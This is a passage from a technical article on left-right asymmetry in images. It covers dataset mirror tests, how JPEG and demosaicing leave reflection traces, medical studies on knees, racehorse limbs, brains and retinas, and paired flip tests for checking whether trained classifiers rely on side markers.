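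A small but real asymmetry can easily fall short of that threshold. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if a network's true accuracy is 52%, a test on 1,000 images will detect the difference from chance only about 35% of the time, and a test on 5,000 images about 88% of the time. However, setting aside more images for testing leaves fewer for training, which may lower the true accuracy.

A poor network doesn't make a mirror test more likely to give a false alarm, but it does make a real asymmetry harder to detect. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows this for a related test. A strong network can also miss an asymmetry, because accuracy measures only whether each answer is right, not how confident the network was. In simulations, *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt and Benjamini, 2016) found that tests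 based on accuracy detected differences less often than statistical tests designed to compare populations. A mirror test result of 50% is therefore more convincing if the same network, trained in the same way, can detect a weak asymmetry that the researchers have added on purpose.

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the test images are independent, but an image and its reflection are not. A network that always gives opposite answers for an image and its reflection gets both right or both wrong. A test set of 1,000 images and their reflections then provides only 1,000 independent results, and a researcher who counts 2,000 will underestimate the margin of error by a factor of about 1.4.

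### Results on photographs

Lin and colleagues ran their main experiment on 700,000 Instagram photographs of people and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. They used networks already trained to recognise everyday objects, hoping they would rely on objects and not on faint traces of image processing. They also tested each network on photographs from another collection, Flickr100M, without further training.

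| Instagram photographs used for training | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr100M |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs, resized | 92% | 57% |
| Random crops | 80% | 59% |
| Random crops, photographs with text removed | 74% | 55% |

By the formula above, the three Instagram results imply a TV of at least 0.84, 0.60 and 0.48. All three are surprisingly high, since people often can't tell whether a photograph is reversed.

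The heatmaps for the first network often highlighted the corners of the photographs, where JPEG compression can leave a trace, so the researchers trained the second network on randomly placed windows of 512 by 512 pixels. Accuracy on the Instagram images fell by 12 points, though some of the fall may have occurred because a crop can also cut out a sign or a wristwatch. On Flickr images, the network trained on whole photographs did 2 points worse than the one trained on crops, which suggests that most of its advantage was specific to the Instagram images.

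Text was the next obvious cue, since reversed writing reveals a reflection. After the researchers used an automatic text detector to exclude photographs with writing, accuracy was still 74%. The remaining cues included wristwatches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, shirt collars, which tend to button on the same side, and phones held up to a mirror. Some groups of heatmaps had no obvious explanation. Others centred on sharp edges, and the researchers suspected that the network was still using some processing traces despite the cropping.

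The Flickr results of 55 to 59% are above chance, so some of the cues carry over to other photographs. But these results are poor estimates of how asymmetric Flickr photographs are, because the networks learned from pictures of people, while Flickr100M also contains landscapes and close-ups. A network trained on Flickr might have done much better.

A separate experiment on portraits gave similar results. A network trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces, reached 81% accuracy on new images from that collection and 60% on another set of faces. The researchers found that people in FFHQ parted their hair in one direction about twice as often as in the other, and that more than two-thirds looked towards the left. A two-to-one imbalance alone allows an accuracy of at most 67%, so the network must have used other information too. The researchers thought the software used to select the faces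 might have selected more faces turned to one side, so they also tested the network on the second set.

### How processing creates a left-right trace

Two operations commute if doing them in either order gives the same result. Reflection and image processing often don't commute, in which case processing can make a symmetric set of images asymmetric.

In a simplified example, the processing step *J* goes through a row of pixel brightnesses from the left, replaces each pair of pixels with their average, and leaves any unpaired pixel at the end unchanged.

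| Order of operations | Three pixels: 2 4 8 | Four pixels: 2 4 8 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then reflect | 3 3 8, then 8 3 3 | 3 3 7 7, then 7 7 3 3 |
| Reflect, then average | 8 4 2, then 6 6 2 | 6 8 4 2, then 7 7 3 3 |

Averaging pixels in pairs from the left and then reflecting the row gives the same result as reflecting first when the row has four pixels, but not always when it has three, because the unpaired pixel is always on the right. Suppose a collection contains the rows 2 4 8 and 8 4 2 equally often, so that it is symmetric. Averaging turns them into 3 3 8 and 6 6 2, whose reflections are 8 3 3 and 2 6 6. The matching pair is on the left in both averaged rows and on the right in both reflections, so a network could tell them apart every time, even though the collection had no left-right signal before averaging.

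Lin and colleagues prove that a symmetric distribution of images stays symmetric if processing commutes with reflection, meaning that processing and reflecting any image gives the same result in either order. An image and its mirror image are equally common before processing, and processing turns them into another pair of mirror images. The converse doesn't always hold, because several operations that fail to commute can balance each other out. They measure how far an operation is from commuting by applying it to an image before and after reflection and averaging the difference between the two results over all pixels.

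They applied this to two standard steps in digital photography. The first is demosaicing. In many cameras, a grid of coloured filters covers the sensor, so each pixel records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. In one row, the filters might alternate between green and red. Reflecting the row leaves this pattern unchanged if the number of pixels is odd, but swaps green and red if it is even. Demosaicing therefore commuted with reflection, meaning that the order of the two operations made no difference, only for images with an odd width.

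The second step is JPEG compression, which divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each. It stores colour at half the resolution, so a colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original. The blocks start at the top left, so any incomplete blocks lie along the right and bottom edges. JPEG compression commuted with reflection only when the width was a multiple of 16. Since no multiple of 16 is odd, the two steps together did not commute at any width.

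### Experiments with random noise

To check whether networks could detect these traces, the researchers generated images of random coloured noise, which has no left-right signal before processing. They trained a new network for each of the nine combinations of three image sizes and three kinds of processing.

| Processing | 99 × 99 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels | 112 × 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Chance | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
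| JPEG compression | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | Chance |
| Both | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |

The networks did no better than chance (50%) in the two cases where processing and reflection commute, and reached nearly perfect accuracy in the other seven. The two chance results are more persuasive than most 50% results because the theory predicts them and the same kind of network succeeded on the rest.

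Cropping removed some traces but not all. The researchers processed noise images of 576 by 576 pixels, then took random 512 by 512 crops that excluded the outer 16 pixels. The networks could no longer beat chance when the images had only been demosaiced or only been compressed, but they reached 100% accuracy when the images had been through both.

Random cropping removes the asymmetry caused by a single grid because it shifts the grid by a random amount, so the reflection of one crop has the same pattern as some other crop of an original. Cropping fails when both grids are present because it moves them together and leaves their relative position unchanged. The filter pattern is symmetric about lines through the middle of a pixel column, whereas the compression blocks are symmetric about lines between columns, so a reflection can preserve either grid but not both, wherever the image is cropped.

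Noise is an extreme case because it contains nothing but these traces for a network to learn. The experiments show that a network can detect the traces, but not how much of the 80% or 74% accuracy on real photographs came from them. Demosaicing is irrelevant to ordinary radiographs because an X-ray detector records only brightness. It matters more for retinal photographs and for slide scanners with colour-filter sensors.

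Other software can cause similar problems. *Reflection Invariance* (Henderson and Izquierdo, 2018) tested a common blurring function that should treat left and right identically. With 32-bit arithmetic, the function gave different results for many images and their reflections, apparently because of rounding errors. The difference disappeared in all the test images when the function used 64-bit arithmetic.

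Starting with a network that already recognises everyday objects doesn't reliably prevent it from using traces of how images were processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 such networks and found that many retained these traces. A simple classifier given only a network's numerical output could often identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used, with more than 80% accuracy for some networks, compared with about 17% by guessing. A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026), deliberately linked compression settings to the categories a network was learning. The stronger the link, the more the network's answers depended on compression. Neither study tested left-right traces, but both show that networks readily pick up details that people can't see.

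### Controls for medical images

A medical mirror test has to rule out several explanations before it can attribute a high accuracy to the body.

A single reversed "R" could be enough to identify a reflection, so researchers should remove physical markers and all lettering, the lettering preferably by cropping, as Quinsten and colleagues did with their knee radiographs. *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI* describes a mirror test in which some of the databases used physical markers to distinguish left from right. The researchers therefore used software to remove everything outside the brain. They processed the test images with a different program from the one they used on the training images, in case the network had learned the outline that the first program left.

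If uncompressed images are available, researchers can reflect them first and then compress the originals and reflections in the same way. This works even when compression and reflection don't commute. In the three-pixel example, both groups would contain 3 3 8 and 6 6 2 equally often, and the network's accuracy would return to chance. Reflecting first can't remove a trace that the camera or scanner has already left, and compressing an old JPEG again doesn't erase the effects of the first compression.

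The reflection step also needs checking. The program jpegtran can flip JPEG files without recompressing them, but according to its Arch Linux manual, *JPEGTRAN(1)*, horizontal mirroring by default leaves any incomplete column of blocks at the right edge unchanged. A network could recognise the reflected images from that strip alone.

Random crops should exclude the image borders and vary in position by at least the width of a compression block. Cropping can't remove every trace of processing, so a further check is whether accuracy stays high after blurring. If it does, it is unlikely to depend on faint pixel patterns. A fall in accuracy would be ambiguous, because blurring can also remove anatomical detail. Stojnić and colleagues found that training with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale together made a network much less sensitive to processing.

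All images of one patient, and their reflections, should go in the same set, either training or test. Suppose a patient with a metal clip on one side of the chest has had two X-rays. If the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, the network may memorise which side the clip is on and use it to recognise the reflection of the second. It could then score above 50% even if clips were equally common on both sides in the population.

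Every image from a hospital may contain a trace of one manufacturer's software. Researchers can test for reliance on such traces by training a network on images from some scanners and testing it on images from another. If accuracy drops sharply, as it did between Instagram and Flickr, the network probably relied partly on the equipment or on some other feature of the first collection. High accuracy on a new scanner is better evidence of an anatomical cue, although scanners from different manufacturers may share a processing step or a convention for positioning patients.

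A mirror test assumes that nobody has flipped the originals, which may be wrong for a hospital archive. If the images are otherwise perfectly asymmetric but 10% of the originals are already mirrored, the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, and if half are mirrored, it falls to chance. Images that the network confidently mislabels are worth inspecting by hand, since some of them may be stored the wrong way round.

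## Which left-right differences have networks found in the body?

A network can learn to identify which side of the body an image shows from the marker in the corner or from the body itself, and you can't tell which from its accuracy. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, left the markers in view and reached an AUC of 0.999. Networks trained without markers have done about as well on knees and brains. The results from eyes are the hardest to interpret, because networks told right eyes from mirrored left eyes with more than 99% accuracy, although ophthalmologists know of no difference that large.

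### Reading the marker

Filice and Frantz wanted their network to read markers. Their practice takes about 500,000 radiographs a year, and up to half lack a properly coded side in the electronic record stored with the image. Viewing software uses this record to find a patient's earlier images for comparison, so a wrong entry can bring up an old X-ray of the opposite limb. The researchers collected 15,405 radiographs of nine body parts, including hands, knees and shoulders, and used the lead markers to sort them into "left", "right" and, if the marker was missing or unreadable, "unknown".

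The "unknown" category discouraged the network from using anatomy. If it recognised an unmarked left hand from the bones, training penalised the answer "left" because the correct label was "unknown". On 46 test images without a readable marker, the network answered "unknown" 38 times. It also gave the correct side for two images whose markers the researchers had thought too incomplete to read. Heatmaps highlighted the lead marker, and the researchers suspect that some errors arose when a technologist's initials on the marker included an "L" or an "R". The 0.999 therefore measures how well the network reads the letter on a marker and is not evidence about whether left and right bones look different.

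### Knees and horse limbs

Quinsten and colleagues cropped the markers out of their training images, so their knee network had to learn from something else. To find out what, they covered one small patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the output changed. In the eight test images they examined this way, the output generally depended most on the fibula and on the lower end of the thigh bone on the opposite side of the knee, where the network may have used the slant of the bone.

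Cropping out the "R" and "L" markers could have introduced another clue. The markers usually appear on opposite sides of the picture, so removing them would tend to leave right knees closer to the left edge and left knees closer to the right edge. But the researchers considered cropping unnecessary for the test images, because a network trained without markers couldn't have learned what they meant. If they did leave those images uncropped, a network that relied on the knee's position should have done badly on them.

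According to the paper's results section, the knee network made no errors on either test set, but the abstract gives accuracies of 99.8% and 99.9%. The 99.9% figure can't be right, because a single error among the second set's 489 images would lower the accuracy to 99.8%. In an earlier round, the researchers repeatedly trained the network on four-fifths of the training images and tested it on the rest. It made eight errors on 2,892 images (0.28%), while radiographers had put the wrong marker on 0.38% of the same images.

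To tell unmirrored left and right knees apart, the network only had to learn which side of the picture the fibula is on. The experiment didn't address the harder question of whether a left knee still differs from a mirrored right knee.

Costa da Silva, Mishra and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this, though in horses, in *Classification of racehorse limb radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*. They trained networks to sort radiographs into 48 standard views, each defined by the joint, the direction of the beam, and whether the limb was front or hind, left or right. Before training, they rotated or mirrored the images into a standard position, with the outer side of the limb on the left of the picture, which removed the most obvious sign of whether the limb was a left or a right one.

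The best network chose the correct view for 87.8% of the test images. Most of its errors confused left and right, and it was correct 99.0% of the time if those are ignored. It identified the side correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Markers don't explain this, because only 19.3% of the radiographs had one, and the paper's percentages imply that the network chose the correct view for about 84% of the test images with a marker and 89% of those without. Heatmaps highlighted the joints. The researchers kept each horse's images together in either the training set or the test set, so the network couldn't have succeeded by recognising individual horses.

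Costa da Silva and colleagues suggest that the network detected small differences in the size, shape or texture of the bones. Earlier studies had found average differences between the left and right leg bones of Thoroughbreds, and many racehorses do their fast training in only one direction. Individual horses often show the reverse of the average difference, which may explain some of the network's errors.

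The mirroring itself may also have revealed the side. Left and right limbs face opposite ways when seen from the front, so putting the outer side on the left in every image normally means mirroring one limb and not the other. Anything that the X-ray equipment always leaves on one side of the picture would then appear on opposite sides for left and right limbs. This objection applies to the eye studies too.

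### Brain scans

In *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI*, Nishimaki, Iyatomi and Oishi (2025) trained a network to tell original scans from mirrored ones. They wanted to catch files that had lost their record of left and right, which can happen when researchers remove personal details or convert files to another format.

Some laboratories guard against this by attaching a capsule of vitamin E or fish oil that shows up in the scan to the patient's head. The capsule is on the right temple in ADNI2, the Alzheimer's disease collection used for training, and on the left in OASIS1, one of the test collections. A network that relied on the capsule could have been right on ADNI2 and wrong on OASIS1 without having learned anything about the brain. Removing the skull and everything else outside the brain from the images prevented this.

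The network could also have identified mirrored images from traces left by the skull-removal software. If the software always left slightly more tissue on the left of the picture, mirroring the finished image would move that tissue to the right. The researchers avoided this by mirroring the scans first and then running the software on both versions. They also processed the test scans with a second skull-removal program, HD-BET, to check that the network hadn't merely learned the outline left by the first. During training, they rotated and shifted every scan at random so that the brain's position wouldn't help the network.

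After training on 350 scans, the network classified the original and mirrored scans of 3,056 other people. With the first skull-removal program, it made four errors on the originals and six on the mirrored scans. With HD-BET, it made five errors on the originals and four on the mirrored scans. Accuracy was at least 99.8% with either program, so the network was not relying on the outline.

Heatmaps mainly highlighted the right planum temporale, an area on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, and its surroundings. The left planum temporale, which is involved in language, is usually larger. When the network was wrong, the heatmaps highlighted the left side instead. Two of the four misclassified originals had unusual anatomy. One had fluid-filled spaces of unequal size, and the other had a large cyst beside the right temporal lobe.

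The size of the planum temporale can't fully explain the network's accuracy, because the usual asymmetry occurs in only about 65% of people, and a rule that compared the two sides would make far more errors than the network did. The whole brain is also slightly twisted, with the right frontal lobe typically further forward and the left occipital lobe further back, and the network may have combined many such differences. Nishimaki and colleagues say that how the network achieved this accuracy still needs to be investigated. They also describe earlier work in which Friedrich and colleagues used a simpler statistical method to tell right hemispheres from mirrored left ones with about 97% accuracy, and in which the planum temporale was also important.

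A left-right trace from the scanner is unlikely to be the main explanation, although such a trace could lie inside the brain image and remain after the skull is removed. The training scans came from three manufacturers' machines, and the researchers corrected all the scans for uneven brightness after mirroring them. Anatomists had also described the asymmetry of the planum temporale by 1968.

### Right eyes and mirrored left eyes

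A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye. Its two main landmarks are the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, which provides sharp central vision and has the fovea at its centre. The disc is always on the side nearer the nose. *Optic disc and fovea localisation in ultra-widefield scanning laser ophthalmoscope images* (2020) explains that in an ordinary photograph, a disc to the left of the fovea means a left eye and a disc to the right means a right eye. Networks learn this easily. *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Birmingham, Solihull, and Black Country Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a screening collection in which graders recorded the side for only about 65% of the images. The collection's developers built a network to label the side, with an AUC of 0.991.

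Mirroring a photograph of a left eye moves the disc to the right, so that it looks like a right eye. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetry between right and left fundus images identified using convolutional neural networks*, tested whether a network could still tell the two apart. If *R*(*x*) is the probability of image *x* among photographs of right eyes, *L*(*x*) is its probability among photographs of left eyes and *T* is reflection, the two groups are mirror-symmetric when

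*R*(*x*) = *L*(*T*(*x*))

for every image *x*. One person's eyes may differ, as long as the differences don't favour the same side across the population. The design is close to a dataset mirror test. In a mixed collection of originals and reflections, an image with the disc on the right is either an original right eye or a mirrored left eye, and the network has to decide which.

The researchers used 98,038 photographs from a hospital in Changwon, South Korea, all taken with one camera, and 8,000 from ODIR, a public collection of photographs taken with various cameras at several Chinese hospitals. They trained a separate network on each of eight sets. Each network was a DenseNet-121 unless the table names another design.

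| Set | Groups to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right eyes and left eyes, none mirrored | 99.97% |
| 2 | Right eyes and mirrored left eyes | 99.91% |
| 3 | As set 2, with ResNet-50 | 99.86% |
| 4 | As set 2, with VGG19 | 99.37% |
| 5 | As set 2, with ODIR photographs | 91.13% |
| 6 | Mirrored right eyes and left eyes | 99.90% |
| 7 | Right eyes mirrored twice and left eyes mirrored once | 99.95% |
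| 8 | Mirrored left eyes only, divided at random into two groups | 55.1% |

An accuracy of 99.91% implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.998 between the two groups of photographs, so they barely overlap. Whatever the network detected must be present in almost every image.

Set 8 was a control, to check that a network wouldn't find a difference between randomly chosen groups of photographs. The network performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.505. Its accuracy was 55.1%, though random groups should give about 50%, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large on the 5,111 test images reported. But the network put 97.1% of the images in the first group, so it would be right about 55% of the time if about 55% of the images belonged to that group.

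### The eye or the camera?

Kang and colleagues conclude that the maculas of the two eyes differ. Heatmaps highlighted the optic disc in set 1, as expected, but the macula in sets 2 to 7. The researchers don't know what the difference is, but they speculate that the pit in the macula might have a different depth or slope in each eye and so reflect light differently, or that the macula's size, shape or colour might differ.

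The camera could produce the same accuracy without any difference between the eyes. For example, some retinal photographs have a small notch at the edge, and Kaggle (2019) advises users of its diabetic retinopathy collection to look for one when checking whether an image is inverted. Suppose a camera always puts the notch on the right of the picture:

| Feature | Right eye, not mirrored | Left eye, mirrored |
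|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | On the right | On the right |
| Notch | On the right | On the left |

A network could then separate the groups perfectly using the notch. Brighter lighting on one side or a mark on the lens would work equally well. *Taking good retinal images for DR screening* lists dust and fingerprints among the causes of common artefacts. The Changwon team also saved the photographs as JPG files and resized them before mirroring, so in one group only, mirroring could have reversed processing traces like those Lin and colleagues found. The team applied a round mask to every image, which would remove a notch outside the circle but not uneven lighting or dust inside it.

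The control in set 8 can't detect this problem. Every image in that set is a mirrored left eye, so the notch would be on the left in both groups and wouldn't help separate them. Accuracy would be close to 50% however strong the camera's trace was.

Reversing the mirroring doesn't help either. Set 6 has mirrored right eyes and ordinary left eyes, so the notch would be on the left for right eyes and on the right for left eyes, and would still distinguish them. Set 7 mirrors the right eyes twice, which restores the original photographs, so the set is equivalent to set 2. The researchers included these two sets to rule out a fault in the mirroring software, and the sets do that well.

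The heatmaps are better evidence for an anatomical difference. Kang and colleagues argue that JPG compression or a software fault would affect the whole image equally, and that blur from a small pupil would mostly affect the edges, so none of these should make the heatmaps highlight the macula. The focus on the macula also counts against a notch as the cause. But the macula lies near the centre of these photographs, and the researchers had excluded images in which it was far from it. A reflection or smudge at the centre could produce the same heatmap.

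The way photographers frame the eye could also reveal which eye it is. If the macula tends to be slightly right of centre in photographs of both eyes, it will be slightly left of centre in mirrored photographs of left eyes. A network could then identify the side from the macula's position, and the heatmap would correctly highlight the macula, even if the two maculas were perfect mirror images.

Known differences between the eyes are too small to account for the accuracy. *Interocular symmetry and asymmetry in ocular health and disease*, a review, describes several structures in healthy adult eyes as remarkably symmetric. *A-eye* measured eyes in MRI scans of more than 1,100 people. The left and right eyes differed in length by an average of 0.16 mm, while the standard deviation between people was about 1.5 mm in men and 1.75 mm in women. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the best rule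 based on length alone would identify the side about 52% of the time. Combining many small differences could do better, but reaching 99.9% would require either a great many of them or a large difference that nobody has noticed.

The hospital's collection also included eyes with detached retinas or bleeding, and eyes that surgeons had filled with gas or silicone oil. If such eyes made up even 1% of the 9,219 test images in set 2, there were about 92 of them, yet the network made only eight errors in total. A subtle feature of the macula seems unlikely to remain intact so reliably in damaged eyes, whereas the damage would not affect a trace left by the camera.

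Kang and colleagues take the ODIR result as a sign that the asymmetry may be universal, because the photographs came from several makes of camera. They attribute the lower accuracy mainly to varied and poor-quality images, but only 551 of the 8,000 images failed to meet the hospital's standard. If the network had guessed on those and been 99.9% accurate on the rest, it would have scored about 96.5%, not 91.1%. The smaller training set (6,400 images instead of 82,967) and the greater variety of camera traces may each explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers trained a new network on ODIR, and that network could have learned the traces of each camera. The result therefore doesn't show that what the first network learned carries over to other cameras.

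Photographing one eye before the other could create another difference. In the Yangxi Eye Study, nurses photographed every participant's right eye before the left, according to *A self adaptive deep learning method for automated eye laterality detection*. If a hospital does the same without pupil-widening drops, the first flash may shrink both pupils and make the second photograph darker. Tests on Set 8 couldn't detect this difference either, because the set contains only left eyes.

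Some patients may also have had photographs in both the training set and the test set. The researchers selected test images at random and don't mention keeping each patient's images together, so a network might have used the blood vessels to match a test image to a training image of the same eye. This is probably not the main explanation, because in set 2 the network was already 98.97% accurate on the validation images after one pass through the training data, too early to have memorised thousands of individual eyes. Such fast learning suggests that nearly all the images shared a simple cue, from either the eye or the camera.

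### Cross-sections of the retina

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in a second study, *Asymmetry between right and left optical coherence tomography images*, that the lens, flash and room lighting can affect fundus photographs. They therefore used optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images a cross-section of the retina with reflected light and which they describe as free from these factors. They used 129,546 scans from 9,274 patients, saved them without JPG compression, and trimmed both ends of each scan to remove artefacts at the boundary. The networks were again DenseNet-121 unless the table lists another.

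| Set | Groups to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizontal scans: right and left eyes, none mirrored | 99.93% |
| 2 | Horizontal scans: right eyes and mirrored left eyes | 90.33% |
| 3 | As set 2, with ResNet-50 | 88.20% |
| 4 | As set 2, with VGG19 | 92.68% |
| 5 | Horizontal scans: mirrored right eyes and left eyes | 90.24% |
| 6 | Vertical scans: right and left eyes, none mirrored | 86.57% |
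| 7 | Vertical scans: right eyes and mirrored left eyes | 97.93% |
| 8 | Horizontal scans of right eyes only, divided at random | 50.82% |

Sets 2 to 5 are open to the same objection as the photographs, because an OCT machine can also leave traces in fixed positions. The heatmaps are less consistent here. For DenseNet-121 they highlighted the area around the fovea, and for VGG19 the fovea as well. For ResNet-50 they formed a vertical band that extended beyond the retina in both directions. The researchers regard that band as an error, but a trace from the machine could also produce it.

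Set 6 is the most informative because its vertical scans run from the lower macula to the upper macula in both eyes, so the researchers could compare the eyes without mirroring anything. A trace in a fixed position would be the same in both groups, so the network couldn't use it to tell them apart. The network was still right 86.57% of the time, so it must have found some other difference.

That difference may come from how operators aim the scan rather than from an asymmetry between the eyes. If they tend to aim slightly to the right of the fovea, as seen in the picture, the scan will pass closer to the optic disc in a right eye than in a left eye. The network would then be comparing different parts of the retina.

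Patient overlap between the training and test sets is a greater concern here than in the photographs. The collection has an average of more than three scans of each kind per eye, and the researchers assigned 80% of the scans to training. Unless they kept each patient's scans together, which the paper doesn't mention, the training set probably included another scan of the same eye for most test scans. In set 8, the network's training loss fell even though each scan's group was random, so it could memorise individual scans. Because of that randomness, memorising didn't help on the test scans. In set 6, however, every scan of an eye has the same label, so the network could label a test scan correctly by recognising the eye.

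Set 7 provides little evidence about left and right because mirroring a vertical scan swaps the upper and lower parts of the retina, which earlier studies had already found to differ.

### Separating the camera from the eye

Turning the camera upside down would be a more decisive control for the photographs. Researchers would train a network on ordinary photographs of right eyes and mirrored photographs of left eyes, as in set 2. They would then photograph new patients with the same camera upside down, rotate the pictures by 180 degrees to make the eyes upright again, and mirror the left eyes as before. The anatomy would look the same as in training, but everything fixed in the camera's frame would be on the opposite side. A network that relied on the notch would now label right eyes as left and left eyes as right, while one that relied on the macula would remain accurate. The experiment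 would be easiest with a handheld camera.

As a simpler check with the existing data, researchers could split the hospital's photographs by patient, retrain the network, and test it on ODIR without further training to see whether the cue carries over to other cameras.

No independent replication of either eye study seems to have appeared since 2022. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) mirrored photographs of right eyes to match the left ones, but it did so to predict the patient's sex and treated the two retinas as approximate mirror images. The claim that left and right maculas differ in almost everyone remains unproven until someone runs a control that separates the camera's effects from real differences between the eyes. The brain result is much more secure because it agrees with an asymmetry that anatomists had measured independently.

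Kang and colleagues warn that mirroring images during training could bias classifiers for diseases of the macula, such as age-related macular degeneration. But neither eye study trained a network to diagnose a disease, so neither measured this bias. The knee, horse and brain studies also didn't test whether a diagnostic network would use the differences they found. *LightHybridNet* (2026), a classifier for several eye diseases, still gives each ODIR training image a 50% chance of a horizontal flip.

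## How is a trained classifier tested for reliance on side?

Researchers can test whether a trained classifier relies on side by changing or removing the side information in its images and comparing the outputs. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024, 37 of them in detail, for *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.) They conclude that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging don't test for shortcuts or report them. Tests for reliance on side in particular are presumably even rarer.

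### The paired flip test

A paired flip test compares a trained classifier's output for an image with its output for the reflection. Unlike the dataset mirror test, it involves no new training. If *f*(*x*) is the score for image *x* and *T* is reflection, the tester computes *f*(*x*) and *f*(*T*(*x*)) for every test image and reports:

- the mean absolute change, which is the average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*T*(*x*))| over all images
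- the share of images for which the yes-or-no decision changes
- the difference in AUC between the originals and the reflections

In this invented example, a classifier looks for fractures and answers "yes" at a score of 0.5 or more.

| Patient | Fracture | Score, original | Score, mirrored | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
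| C | No | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D | No | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The mean absolute change is 0.10, and one of the four decisions changes because patient B's score drops below 0.5. The AUC is 1.00 before and after the flip, since the two patients with fractures still rank above the two without. A tester who reported only the AUC would overlook the missed fracture. The changes need to be absolute because, if a classifier gives higher scores to images with an "L", a flip may lower those scores and raise the scores of images with an "R", and the average of the signed changes could be near zero.

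The AUC requires a diagnosis for every patient, but the other two measures don't. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester needs to know only how two outputs should be related, not what either should be. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) uses the rule that a classifier should assign an image and its transformed copy to the same class, even if that class is wrong.

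A classifier's output may also change after edits that have nothing to do with side, such as moving the image by a few pixels, so a flip test needs a baseline. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used one in a related experiment. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, then replaced each radiograph with another patient's. Four systems changed between 48.4% and 59.5% of their correct answers when the correct answer for the new radiograph was the opposite. But they also changed between 17.7% and 25.7% when the correct answer stayed the same, so only the difference between the two rates reflects the finding. For a fifth system, Mistral-Small-4-119B, the rates were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. In a flip test, the tester can similarly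 subtract the share of decisions that change after a small shift of the image from the share that change after a reflection.

A result of zero doesn't prove that a classifier is sound. One of the eight systems, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question whatever the radiograph showed, so it would pass any flip test. Small changes are also unsurprising in a network whose training images included reflections. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) compared several transformations on small everyday photographs. Turning them upside down changed the answer for more than half of the test images, whereas left-right reflection had the least effect because the training data contained mirrored images.

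### What should change after a flip

The score for "fracture present" should be invariant, so any change counts against the classifier. The scores for "fracture on the left" and "fracture on the right" should be equivariant and swap. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.85 for a fracture on the left and 0.05 for one on the right. After the reflection it should give 0.05 for the left and 0.85 for the right. The tester should therefore compare the left score after the flip with the right score before it:

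|*f*_left(*T*(*x*)) − *f*_right(*x*)|

Comparing the two left scores would register a change of 0.80 and penalise the classifier for being right.

Side markers complicate this rule. A radiologist who sees a reversed "L" beside a fracture knows that the image is mirrored and the fracture is still on the patient's left. A classifier that can detect the reversed letter might reasonably keep its original left or right output. Before requiring the outputs to swap, the tester should remove the marker or replace it with a normal letter that matches the mirrored anatomy.

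### Separating the marker from the anatomy

If the score for "fracture present" changes after a flip, the cause is still unclear. The flip moves the anatomy to the other side of the picture, moves the marker too, and turns its letter into a shape that the classifier may never have encountered. A four-way edit separates the anatomy from the marker by changing each one alone and then both together. These are invented scores for one radiograph:

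| | Original marker | Altered marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Original anatomy** | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| **Mirrored anatomy** | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The altered marker is reversed and on the opposite side, as it would be after an ordinary flip, so the lower right cell is the ordinary flip test. That test alone would show a fall of 0.44 in the score. Altering the marker lowers the score by 0.45 if the anatomy is in its original position and by 0.42 if it is mirrored. Mirroring the anatomy lowers the score by 0.02 with the original marker and raises it by 0.01 with the altered one. On average, the marker accounts for 0.435 of the 0.44 fall and the anatomy for 0.005.

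To mirror only the anatomy, the tester cuts out the marker, fills the gap with nearby background, reflects the image and pastes the marker back in its original place. This can leave visible edges, which may affect the classifier's output. The safest approach is to cut and paste in all four versions, including the one that looks like the original. Pasting random patches of the same size is a further check, which DeGrave and colleagues used when they swapped markers between COVID-19 radiographs.

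Some classifiers would pass an ordinary flip test and fail this one. Suppose the score stays at 0.80 when both the marker and the anatomy change but falls to 0.35 when only one does. The classifier is responding to whether the two agree. That would be useful in a program designed to detect situs inversus, where the heart is on the unusual side and the marker is correct, but it would be a fault in a fracture classifier.

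The fall of 0.45 may only mean that the classifier handles a reversed letter badly, not that it treats "L" as a sign of a fracture. To find out, the tester can replace the "L" with a normal "R" in the same style and place. If the score falls to 0.35, the classifier is using the letter itself. If the score stays near 0.80, the choice of letter doesn't matter, and the tester can next move the "L" without reversing it and reverse it without moving it. A hospital that never stores mirrored images might tolerate poor handling of reversed letters, but not a classifier that uses the letter as evidence.

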